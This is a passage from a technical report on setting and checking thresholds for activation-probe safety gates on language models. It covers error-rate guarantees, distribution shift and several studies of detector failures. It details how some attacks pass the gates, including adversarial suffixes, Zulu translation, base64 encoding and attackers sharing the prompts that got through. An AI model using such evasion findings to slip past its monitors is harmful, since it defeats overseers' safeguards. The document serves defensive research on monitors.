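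The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality also gives a high-probability guarantee for independent data, but for every threshold at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the FPR measured on the calibration set differs from the true FPR at every threshold by no more than

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 4.3 percentage points, so a threshold that flags 1% of the calibration prompts is guaranteed only to have an FPR of at most 5.3%. To guarantee an FPR of at most 1%, the developer would need at least 18,445 harmless prompts, even with a threshold that flagged none of them. The inequality is loose at low FPRs because it allows the same margin at every threshold, while the sampling error is much smaller at an FPR of 1% than at 50%. However, it holds for all thresholds at once, so the developer can look at the results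 for every threshold before choosing one.

*Learn then Test* (2021) is a more flexible method that can control several error rates together. It treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test and corrects for the number of tests, so that with high probability every threshold it accepts meets the developer's targets. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, use it for probes on models that control robots. They require a low FPR and a high rate of detecting failures before they happen, then choose the accepted threshold that detects the most failures in time. On tasks included in the calibration data, both targets held in every certified run. On tasks missing from it, the FPR target held in only 40% to 86% of certified runs.

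For a target of 1%, 95% confidence where it applies, and 1,000 harmless prompts, the methods give these results:

| Method | What it guarantees | Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | FPR of at most 1% on average over calibration sets | Exchangeable data | 10th largest score |
| Certified rule (Neyman–Pearson) | FPR of at most 1% with 95% probability | Independent data from one distribution | 5th largest score |
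| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | A bound on the FPR at every threshold, with 95% probability | Independent data from one distribution | None |
| Learn then Test | Limits on several error rates together, with 95% probability | Independent data from one distribution | Depends on the targets |

None of these guarantees holds if the distribution of harmless prompts changes, although weighted conformal prediction can correct for some kinds of shift.

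### Checking a later false-positive rate

Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the tenth largest of 1,000 scores, and the gate later flags 20 of 1,000 new harmless prompts, twice the target. If the true FPR were exactly 1%, the chance of 20 or more alarms would be about 0.3%. This calculation ignores the error in the threshold itself, so a developer who relied on it might wrongly conclude that the prompts had changed.

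The correct calculation uses both samples. If nothing has changed, all 2,000 scores come from one distribution, and each of the highest scores is about equally likely to come from either sample. At least 20 new prompts score above the tenth largest calibration score exactly when at most 9 of the 29 highest scores come from the calibration set. The probability of this is about the same as that of getting at most 9 heads in 29 coin tosses, or 3%. The result is still unusual, but ten times as likely as it first appeared.

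In general, the number $K$ of alarms among $n$ new harmless prompts follows a beta-binomial distribution, which combines the uncertainty in the threshold with the randomness of the new sample:

$$K \sim \text{BetaBinomial}(n,\; r,\; m-r+1).$$

*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives the equivalent result for conformal prediction. Sampling error is a poor explanation for the observed count if a count that high would be very unlikely under this distribution.

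Gao used this check on a monitor for agents that had read injected instructions. The threshold was the fifth largest of 100 calibration scores. The monitor flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases (18.7%), against a target of 10%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more alarms would have been 0.17%, so they probably came from different distributions.

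In Biswas's tests of prompt-injection detectors, the FPRs furthest above target are too high to be explained by the finite sample used to set the threshold. For example, if a threshold is the fourth largest of 399 harmless scores, its true FPR on similar prompts should be between about 0.3% and 2.2%, but the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model flagged 14.5% of harmless documents.

A count within the expected range is weaker evidence, because a real change can go undetected in a small sample. If the true FPR had risen to 2%, a test on 1,000 prompts would produce 20 or more alarms only about half the time.

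### Minimizing a weighted cost instead

All of these rules start from a limit on false alarms. Google DeepMind chose the thresholds for its Gemini probes differently, by minimizing a weighted average of error rates. For a threshold $\tau$ with error rates $e_i(\tau)$ on the validation datasets, Kramár and colleagues choose

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The weight is 50 for false positives on ordinary harmless prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. The validation data contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the chosen threshold minimized 50 times the false positive rate (FPR) plus 5 times the false negative rate (FNR). Raising the FPR by 0.1 percentage points is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the FNR by more than 1 point. The weight of 2 affected only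 the scores used to compare methods on test data.

These weights apply to error rates, and harmless prompts are far more common than harmful ones. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, blocking 1% of harmless prompts produces about 1,000 times as many errors as missing 1% of harmful ones. The weights therefore treat one missed attack as about 100 times as bad as one blocked harmless prompt, even though they count the rate of blocked harmless prompts ten times as heavily.

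The result depends strongly on the weights. Kramár and colleagues began with a weight of 1 for missed attacks and raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many. For the probe design they selected, the change raised the FPR on ordinary short prompts from 0.21% to 0.7% and lowered the FNR on short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6%.

A weighted cost counts both kinds of error, so it can favor a threshold with an FPR of 1.1% over one with an FPR of 1% if the first catches many more attacks. Kramár and colleagues also tried a measure with hard limits on the FPR, but found its sudden jumps confusing. A weighted cost, however, sets no ceiling on false alarms. Adding a new kind of attack to the validation data can change the threshold, and therefore the FPR, even if the harmless prompts stay the same.

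A developer who needs a ceiling on the FPR can still use weighted loss to choose among the thresholds that meet it. Every threshold stricter than the certified one has the same FPR or a lower one, so the guarantee still holds.

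## How a change in the scores changes each error rate

A gate's false-positive rate depends only on harmless prompts and its false-negative rate only on harmful ones, so a shift can change one rate without changing the other. If the threshold stays fixed, higher scores on harmless prompts cause more false positives, and lower scores on harmful prompts cause more false negatives. A developer who measures only one error rate after a shift therefore doesn't know the other.

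### An example with normal curves

Suppose the raw scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and those of harmful prompts follow one with mean 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The developer sets the threshold at 2.326, which 1% of harmless scores and about 75% of harmful scores exceed.

In general, let the harmless scores have mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, the harmful scores $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$, and let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard normal curve below $z$. For a threshold $t$,

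$$\text{FPR} = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}\right), \quad \text{TPR} = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}\right), \quad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2}}\right).$$

With the threshold fixed at 2.326, different changes in the scores have these effects:

| Change in the scores | FPR | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
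| All scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 0.24% | 57% | 0.983 |
| Harmless scores spread 30% wider | 3.7% | 75% | 0.966 |
| Harmless scores rise by 2 | 37% | 75% | 0.760 |
| Harmful scores fall by 1 | 1% | 37% | 0.921 |

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) defines a gate as failing closed if its FPR at least doubles and failing open if its FPR falls to half or less. By this definition, the gate fails closed when all scores rise by 0.5 and fails open when they all fall by 0.5. Failing closed is easier to notice because users complain about blocked requests. A gate that fails open draws fewer complaints and misses more attacks.

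The last row of the table is worse for the developer because detection has halved, but the false alarm rate looks normal and the AUROC is still above 0.9. Only a test on harmful prompts of the new kind would reveal the problem.

A wider spread raises the FPR even though the average harmless score stays at zero, because more scores lie far from the average. A developer who tracks only the average would miss this increase. When Shire and Kim tested probes on updated language models, a shift combined with a change in spread explained the new FPRs much better than a shift alone.

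### Four kinds of shift

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes three kinds of shift according to which probabilities change. An activation gate is also exposed to a fourth kind, a change in the language model, because its scores depend on the model as well as the prompt.

| Shift | What changes | FPR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
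| Different inputs (covariate shift) | The prompts that people send | Moves if harmless scores change | Moves if harmful scores change |
| Different prevalence (prior probability shift) | Only the share of prompts that are harmful | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Different meaning of "harmful" (concept shift) | Which prompts count as harmful | Can move | Can move |
| Different model | The activations for the same prompts | Can move | Can move |

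The first two categories can overlap, since a wave of attacks changes both the inputs and the prevalence. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) avoids this ambiguity by using "covariate shift" only when the inputs within a class change. This convention also suits a gate, because a change in inputs affects its error rates only if it changes the scores within a class.

A change in prevalence affects precision but neither error rate, as long as the scores within each class keep the same distribution. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, give the example of an epidemic, in which more people fall ill but the disease causes the same symptoms, so a diagnostic test still detects the same share of cases. Webb and Ting had objected that class proportions rarely change without something else changing too. Fawcett and Flach reply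 that this is mainly a problem when the features determine the class, as when good weather and a free afternoon determine whether someone plays golf.

The subgroups within a class can grow at different rates, which matters for safety gates. Suppose a gate catches 90% of one attack family and 15% of another. If 160 attacks come from the first family and 40 from the second, it catches 150 of 200, or 75%. If the second family grows to 160 attacks, the gate catches 168 of 320, or 52.5%, even though no prompt's score has changed and it still catches the same share of each family.

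Redefining "harmful" can change a gate's FPR and detection rate without changing any score. Suppose a gate flags 100 of 10,000 harmless prompts and 150 of 200 harmful ones. The developer's stricter policy then reclassifies 100 of the harmless prompts as harmful, including 40 that the gate had flagged. The gate still flags the same 250 prompts, but its FPR falls from 1% to 0.6% and its detection rate from 75% to 63%. Meta, for example, changed the list of hazards between releases of Llama Guard, its text-based safety classifier, so Shire and Kim left successive releases out of their main comparisons.

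If the language model changes, the same prompts with the same labels produce different activations. The probe's weights were fitted to the old activations, so scores in either class can rise, fall or spread out.

### Why AUROC can stay the same

If there are no ties, AUROC is the probability $P(S_1 > S_0)$ that a random harmful score $S_1$ exceeds a random harmless score $S_0$. Replacing every score $s$ with $h(s)$, where $h$ is any strictly increasing function, doesn't change AUROC, because $h(S_1) > h(S_0)$ exactly when $S_1 > S_0$. *proxymate* (2026) uses this proof to argue that rescaling scores can't repair a poor ranking.

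The proof also applies to many changes other than adding a constant. For example, doubling every score in the example would leave AUROC at 0.983 but raise the FPR to 12% and the detection rate to 97%.

Real shifts rarely change all scores by the same rule, but AUROC can still barely change when the FPR rises sharply, because AUROC averages over all harmless prompts and the FPR depends on the few with the highest scores. Suppose 3% of harmless prompts now come from a new group of users, such as security engineers, and score just above the threshold. The FPR rises from 1% to about 4%, so the gate blocks about four times as many harmless prompts. The new group's prompts still score below about three quarters of the harmful ones, so AUROC falls only from 0.983 to 0.976.

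*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports a similar pattern when a detector moves between subject domains. Average AUROC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943, but thresholds set for an FPR of 5% produced a median FPR of 7%, and more than 26% in the worst 5% of cases.

A developer with labeled prompts of both kinds can check whether the two classes have moved closer together or only moved relative to the threshold. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two effects. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies it to the decisions of language models, gives the formulas

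$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{TPR}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(\text{TPR}) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})\right].$$

The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, and the criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. In the example, $d'$ is 3 and $c$ is 0.83. When all scores rise by 0.5, $c$ falls to 0.33 but $d'$ stays at 3, so raising the threshold by 0.5 would restore both error rates. When only the harmful scores fall by 1, $d'$ drops to 2, and no threshold can restore both error rates.

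These formulas assume the two curves are equally wide. If only the harmless scores spread out, $d'$ falls to 2.46 even though the means are still 3 apart. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the model that allows unequal widths, but fitting it requires measurements at more than one threshold.

Some shifts do damage the ranking. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested five activation-based detectors. Their AUROC was at least 0.996 on a broad set of harmful and harmless prompts, but between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 matched pairs. Depending on the detector, 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless prompts in those pairs scored above the threshold. This resembles the row of the table in which harmless scores rise by 2. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) encoded both harmful and harmless prompts in base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, and every kind of score lost its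 separation.

### Why low target rates are fragile

The same change in the scores multiplies a low FPR by more than a high one. For normal curves the factors are:

| Target FPR | After harmless scores rise by 0.5 | After they spread 30% wider |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 22% (2.2 times) | 16% (1.6 times) |
| 5% | 12.6% (2.5 times) | 10.3% (2.1 times) |
| 1% | 3.4% (3.4 times) | 3.7% (3.7 times) |
| 0.1% | 0.48% (4.8 times) | 0.87% (8.7 times) |

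Raising all scores has a larger proportional effect at low targets because a normal curve falls by a growing proportion with each step into its tail. An increase of $\delta$ multiplies the density of prompts at a score $s$ by $e^{s\delta - \delta^2/2}$, which grows with $s$. For $\delta = 0.5$, the factor is 1.7 at the threshold for a 10% target and 2.8 at the threshold for a 1% target, and it is larger at every score above each threshold. A wider spread has an even stronger effect at low targets because it moves each score in proportion to its distance from the mean.

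The looser gate's FPR changes more in percentage points. The rise of 0.5 adds 12 points to an FPR of 10% but only 2.4 points to an FPR of 1%. Whether the percentage-point change or the relative change matters more depends on the developer's limits. For example, a review team that can handle 1% of harmless traffic will struggle with 3.4%, even though the increase is only 2.4 points.

Shire and Kim compared FPR targets of 1% and 5% on 18 combinations of model update and dataset. The FPR at least doubled or fell by at least half in 11 combinations at the 1% target and in 6 at the 5% target. In each of the ten cases where it at least doubled at 1%, the factor was smaller at 5%. The largest average increase was 17-fold at 1% and 5-fold at 5%.

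A loose target is not necessarily safe. Shire and Kim also tested whether the threshold missed its target by more after the update than before it, when sampling error was the only cause of a miss. Across seven updates tested with the same dataset, they detected a larger miss in two at the 1% target and in six at the 5% target. The FPR varies less between samples at 5%, which makes a real change easier to detect, but they report that this does not explain the difference and that they do not know why the two tests disagree.

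### Where normal curves mislead

Real scores can have heavier tails than a normal curve, meaning that extreme scores are more common. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom is a standard heavy-tailed curve. If harmless scores followed it, a developer who assumed a normal curve would set the threshold for a 0.05% target FPR at 3.29 standard deviations above the mean, but the true FPR would be about 0.5%, ten times the target. Setting the threshold from ranked harmless scores avoids this error.

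Very heavy tails would reverse the rule about low targets. On this curve, raising the scores by 0.5 multiplies an FPR of 10% by 2.5, an FPR of 1% by 1.7 and an FPR of 0.1% by only 1.3. The thresholds for low targets lie far out, where the curve is so flat that a small shift carries few extra prompts across them. Probe scores seem to lie between these extremes. In eight of the nine cases that Shire and Kim checked, the top 1% of harmless scores began further out than they would on a normal curve, yet the lower target was still more fragile.

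The normal model can fit even worse for harmful scores, which often come from several attack families. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used twelve attack families to test detectors that rely on a model's internal signals. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and harmful prompts. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA, an attack that adds a suffix to a harmful request. At an FPR of 5.4%, two normal curves of equal width with that AUROC would give a detection rate of about 73%, but the actual rate was 11.4%. A slightly lower threshold raised the FPR to 7.6% and the detection rate to 100%, compared with 79% under the normal curves.

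This is probably because the SAA prompts have nearly the same score. They share one underlying request and differ mainly in their suffixes, so moving the threshold slightly past that score catches almost all of them. But a lack of variety in the requests can't fully explain the misses. Tehabsim and colleagues attached the suffixes to 850 different requests, and MTK still caught only 11.2% at the stricter threshold.

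For a family with such concentrated scores, a small shift can reduce the detection rate from 100% to almost zero. An average over families can hide this. At the same threshold on Llama-2, MTK caught 57% of attacks on average across the twelve families, but 96% of one collection of jailbreaks found in the wild and 3% of requests translated into Zulu.

### Attackers choose their prompts

Most shifts in the scores have causes unrelated to the gate, such as users finding new tasks or the developer updating the model. But attackers look for prompts that score below the threshold, so the gate's decisions influence which attacks it faces next.

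Suppose the gate in the example catches 75% of this month's attacks, and the attackers discard the blocked prompts and share the rest. If half of next month's attacks are copies of the shared prompts and the other half resemble the original mixture, the gate passes every copy and catches 75% of the others, so the detection rate falls to 37.5%. The attackers only need to see which prompts worked, not to know anything about the probe or its threshold.

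Attackers can also invent new methods, which a collection of past attacks won't include. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that an adversary can introduce any kind of shift, including changes in several probabilities at once, which they considered impossible to correct at the time. A larger test set reduces only sampling error. Tehabsim and colleagues likewise note that their confidence intervals cover the attack families they tested but not unseen strategies.

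The FPR is easier to predict, because most people who send harmless prompts are not trying to get past the gate. An attacker who changes only the harmful prompts does not change the FPR, so a stable FPR is not evidence that the gate still catches attacks.

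## When prompts in use differ from the prompts used for calibration

A threshold set on prompts written for a dataset tends to flag too many of the prompts that real people send. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts flagged as many as 30% of harmless prompts from chatbot users. Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts brings the false-positive rate (FPR) back near its target, but the gate then catches far fewer attacks. Other experiments suggest that thresholds transfer poorly partly because probes learn the wording and format of their training datasets as well as whether a request is harmful.

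### Thresholds from curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested five detectors on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Four of the detectors use the model's internal signals. One is an ordinary linear probe. MTK compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 stored prompts, half of them harmless. HiddenDetect checks the activations for signs of refusal. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients, which measure how small changes to the model's weights would affect its output, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, is included for comparison. It doesn't use activations, and it flags text to which a language model assigns low probability.

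Each threshold was set for a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions for training language models. The FPR was then measured on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real chatbot users.

| Detector, target FPR 5% | Lowest and highest FPR on ToxicChat across the four models | Models with an FPR of 9% or less |
|---|---:|---:|
| MTK | 11.6% to 27.2% | 0 |
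| Linear probe | 12.4% to 19.8% | 0 |
| GradSafe | 7.8% to 30.4% | 1 |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6% to 9.8% | 3 |
| Windowed perplexity | 12.2% to 17.4% | 0 |

Out of 1,000 harmless prompts from these users, a gate built on MTK would stop between 116 and 272 instead of 50. (The table is not a ranking of the original detectors, since some of the versions tested are adaptations.)

MTK and the linear probe had already used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. Dolly prompts therefore got unusually low scores, which made the threshold too low for ToxicChat. But this overlap can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity uses no example prompts and still exceeded its target on all four models.

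### Chance, and the cases that transferred

With only 200 calibration prompts, some of the excess could be due to chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that if the Dolly and ToxicChat prompts had come from the same distribution, the measured FPR would have stayed below about 9% in 95% of tests. This limit accounts for random variation in both the threshold and the test sample, as does the beta-binomial check described earlier.

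Sixteen of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 9%. About one in 20 would exceed a 95% limit by chance alone, and most combinations still exceeded it after correction for the number of tests. The researchers also reset MTK's threshold on ToxicChat samples no larger than the Dolly sample. This gave a lower FPR than the Dolly threshold, so the gap comes from the kind of prompts used for calibration, not their number.

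The four combinations within the limit are HiddenDetect on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, and GradSafe on Llama-2. HiddenDetect is of little use to a developer on Llama-3 and Mistral, where it caught only 13% and 4% of attacks. The two Llama-2 results are better evidence that a threshold can transfer. GradSafe caught 78% of attacks and HiddenDetect 62%, both with an FPR of 7.8%. On harmless prompts from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT logs, their FPRs were 9.6% and 10.0%, about twice the target.

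Of the 20 detector-model combinations, 19 flagged more than 5% of the WildChat prompts labeled harmless. Software assigned those labels, so attacks mislabeled as harmless could inflate these rates. Removing prompts with obvious jailbreak wording changed the rates little, although this check would miss subtler attacks.

Thresholds set on one of the two collections of real-user prompts worked better on the other collection than thresholds set on Dolly did, though not perfectly. A developer without logs from their own service would therefore probably do better to calibrate on prompts from another chatbot's users than on written instructions like Dolly's.

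### The cost of a threshold that fits real prompts

When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, the FPR on other ToxicChat prompts returned to roughly 5%. For the linear probe on Llama-2, mean detection across the twelve attack families fell from 0.954 to 0.705. The linear probe lost detections on the other models too:

| Model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Mean detection, Dolly threshold | Mean detection, 5% target on ToxicChat | Mean detection, 1% target on ToxicChat |
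|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The new threshold didn't make the probe worse at telling attacks from harmless prompts. The probe had detected 95.4% of attacks only at a threshold that also blocked a fifth of harmless requests. An evaluation that measured the FPR on Dolly and the detection rate on attacks would have paired that 95.4% with an FPR near 5%, a combination the gate could not achieve on real users' prompts.

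At the 1% target, the linear probe on Llama-3 caught 41.6% of attacks, the highest rate for any internal detector on any model. On the same model, MTK ranked prompts better than the probe (mean AUROC 0.962 versus 0.938) but caught only 17.4% of attacks.

Some attack families went almost entirely undetected. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA, the attack that adds a suffix to a harmful request, but at the 5% target it caught only 0.2% of these prompts. As on Llama-2, the SAA prompts probably have such similar scores that almost all of them fall below the threshold.

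The suffix caused these misses on Llama-3. In a larger test with 850 different harmful requests, MTK caught 0.7% with the suffix and 96.9% without it. At the 1% target, windowed perplexity caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, because the suffixes are improbable text, but its average detection rate across the twelve families never exceeded 17.1%. Because its strengths are the opposite of MTK's, combining it with an internal detector could help, although the combined gate would need its own threshold.

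Eleven of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model missed more than 80% of the prompts in at least one family of 50 or more, despite an AUROC of at least 0.85 on that family. Excluding SAA, nine combinations still did so, mostly because of requests translated into Zulu. These were published attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors, so a determined attacker would probably evade them more often.

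### Adding examples of a missed attack

If a gate misses one family, a developer could add examples of that family to the detector's reference data. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this with MTK. They replaced 200 of its 800 stored harmful prompts with prompts in the style of SAA, none from the test set, and set a new threshold for an FPR of 5%. They averaged the results over three versions of the stored set.

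| Model | SAA detection before | SAA detection after | Other eleven families before | Other eleven families after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the change fixed the SAA problem but lowered detection of the other families by six or seven percentage points. On Mistral, it made everything worse, and detection of the other families fell to 9.5%. Replacing the same 200 prompts with ordinary harmful ones instead left that figure at 41.7%, so the SAA examples caused most of the fall. On Llama-2, replacing them with ordinary harmful prompts also lowered detection of the other families, to 55.5%, which suggests that the SAA examples had little to do with the small loss on that model.

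This is partly because MTK flags prompts whose position among the stored prompts is unusual for a harmless prompt, rather than measuring harmfulness directly. On every model except Mistral, SAA prompts had fewer harmful examples among their nearest neighbors than harmless prompts did. New examples change these positions for every prompt, including attacks from other families.

Even randomly redrawing the stored prompts can change MTK's results. When Tehabsim and colleagues did this and kept the test prompts fixed, MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The published configuration ranked first or second by mean AUROC among 50 random seeds on each of the four models. The researchers draw no conclusion about how MTK's developers chose the seeds, but a developer who uses the method with newly drawn prompts should expect somewhat worse results than the published ones.

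### What probes learn from their training data

If a probe has learned to recognize harmful requests in general, it should work on a new collection of them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this on seven models in *False Sense of Security*. They trained each probe on one harmless dataset, Alpaca, and one of two harmful datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on Alpaca and BeaverTails was 99.5% accurate on new prompts from those datasets. On other datasets, it flagged 14% of harmless Dolly prompts and caught only 29% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench. Across all seven models and both harmful training datasets, no probe caught more than 30.5% of the HarmBench requests.

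To test what the probes had learned, the researchers asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in requests while keeping the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that had been almost perfect on the original datasets flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless rewrites. GPT-4o then rephrased the rewrites without changing their meaning. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of AdvBench rewrites flagged fell from 79% to 4%. Much of the probe's score therefore depended on how the requests in these datasets were phrased.

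Individual words also affected the probes' results. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process.

These experiments establish that the probes used superficial cues, but they do not show whether the activations contain better ones. The harmless training prompts were ordinary instructions, so a probe could fit the training data without separating the form of a harmful request from its content. Some of the rewrites are also in odd English that users are unlikely to type. Wang and colleagues found that the models, when asked directly, correctly labelled at least 96.5% of HarmBench and 99.2% of AdvBench, and they conclude that the weakness lies in the probes. That comparison would be more convincing if it had included the harmless rewrites, on which the probes failed most clearly.

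The study's baseline, a naive Bayes classifier that used only the frequencies of words and short phrases, reached 84% to 100% accuracy on new prompts from its training sources. A classifier can therefore separate the datasets without using meaning, but this doesn't show that the probes rely on the same words.

### Testing on a dataset the probe has never seen

Training on a wider range of data helps but does not solve the problem. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections hidden in emails or tool outputs. Fomin merged two datasets that share a system prompt, then trained a probe on 16 of the resulting 17 and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset (leave-one-dataset-out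 evaluation). Ordinary cross-validation instead puts prompts from every dataset in both the training and the test data.

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The right-hand column pools scores from 17 separately trained probes. Some of the drop may come from differences in scale between the probes rather than from poor ranking within a dataset.

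The results for single datasets are easier to apply to a gate. The Llama probe flagged 0.8% of new, harmless Enron emails when its training data included other emails from that corpus, and 17.4% when it included none. At the same threshold of 0.5, it flagged only 0.4% of unseen Dolly prompts. The FPR on unseen harmless data was thus more than 40 times as high for Enron as for Dolly, and a developer who tested only on Dolly would not have discovered the higher rate.

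Detection rates for unseen attacks also varied, from 42.8% on HarmBench to 98.9% on InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs. The probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none of the InjecAgent attacks, so success with one language model is weak evidence of success with another.

A comparison with Wang and colleagues' results suggests how much the variety of training data matters. On the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, their probes caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench after training on one harmful dataset. Fomin's probe caught 90.8% without training on AdvBench, but its training data included HarmBench, whose requests produce similar activations. When Fomin left both datasets out of training, accuracy on the two together fell by 26.5 percentage points to 44.6%. Some of the apparent transfer to AdvBench therefore came from training on HarmBench.

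Probes can still be the better choice for some attacks. At an FPR of 3.0% on harmless datasets, Fomin's probe caught 60.4% of indirect prompt injections, against 27.4% for Llama Guard 3, Meta's text-based classifier. Llama Guard did better on direct harmful requests, catching 97.4% against the probe's 63.9%. The probe's results also depended heavily on the FPR target, and at an FPR of 0.4% it caught 20.5% of the injections.

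### Shortcut features

Five of the datasets contain only harmless prompts and six contain only malicious ones, so a classifier could predict a prompt's label by recognizing its source dataset. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the source dataset from the activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time.

To find which parts of a probe depend on such clues, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, so that each feature ideally represents one concept. Let $w_j$ be the weight that a probe gives feature $j$ after training on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after training without dataset $i$. The feature's retention is

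$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A feature whose weight stays at 2 whichever dataset is missing has a retention of 1. If its weight falls from 2 to 0.06 when one dataset is missing, its retention is 0.03. One feature in the analysis had a retention of about that value. Fomin calls features with a retention below 0.5 shortcuts. By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 were on Gemma-3-27B. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. On Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 gives 7 shortcuts and a cutoff of 0.7 gives 28.

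Removing all 14 of these shortcut features changed the AUROC on unseen datasets by only 0.001, and other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the poor transfer.

In a second experiment on the raw activations, Fomin deleted the 16 directions that best identified a prompt's source dataset and retrained the probe. Average accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, while deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of email injections and fell by 34 points on InjecAgent. Apparently some directions that identify a dataset also help to identify attacks, so a developer can't delete the information about datasets without losing some of the information about attacks.

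Five other interventions on the same model, including reweighting the datasets and training the probe against a dataset classifier, changed average accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.4 points. None used labeled prompts from the unseen dataset, though a developer may be able to collect such prompts after a shift.

### Which parts of the signal survive

How a probe draws its boundary affects how well it transfers. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared several methods on nine models and seven safety benchmarks, training on six and testing on the seventh. Logistic regression, the usual method for a linear probe, chooses the weights that best separate the training prompts. A class-mean probe, which is cruder, averages the activations of harmless and harmful prompts separately, then checks which average is closer to a new prompt's activations.

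Sim and Park measured separation as the gap between the average harmless and harmful scores, divided by the spread within each class. For the logistic probes, separation fell from 2.80 on the training benchmarks to 0.85 when the held-out benchmark was one of three they had classed as hard. For the class-mean probes, it fell only from 1.05 to 0.96.

If the scores were normally distributed with equal variance, these separations would imply that, at an FPR of 5%, the logistic probe's detection rate would fall from about 88% on familiar data to 21% on the hard benchmarks. The class-mean probe's would fall from about 28% to 25%. Both would be similarly weak on the hard benchmarks, but tests on familiar data would overstate the logistic probe's performance far more. The logistic probe probably does so well in training because it exploits any difference between the classes in the training benchmarks,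 including differences peculiar to them.

The complete detectors, which combine scores from all layers, show a similar pattern:

| Method | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | AUROC, hard unseen benchmarks | Detection at 5% FPR, hard unseen benchmarks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Class means | 0.883 | 0.837 | 37.5% |
| Logistic boundary | 0.950 | 0.825 | 33.8% |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.942 | 0.789 | 20.2% |
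| All three combined | 0.955 | 0.821 | 29.1% |

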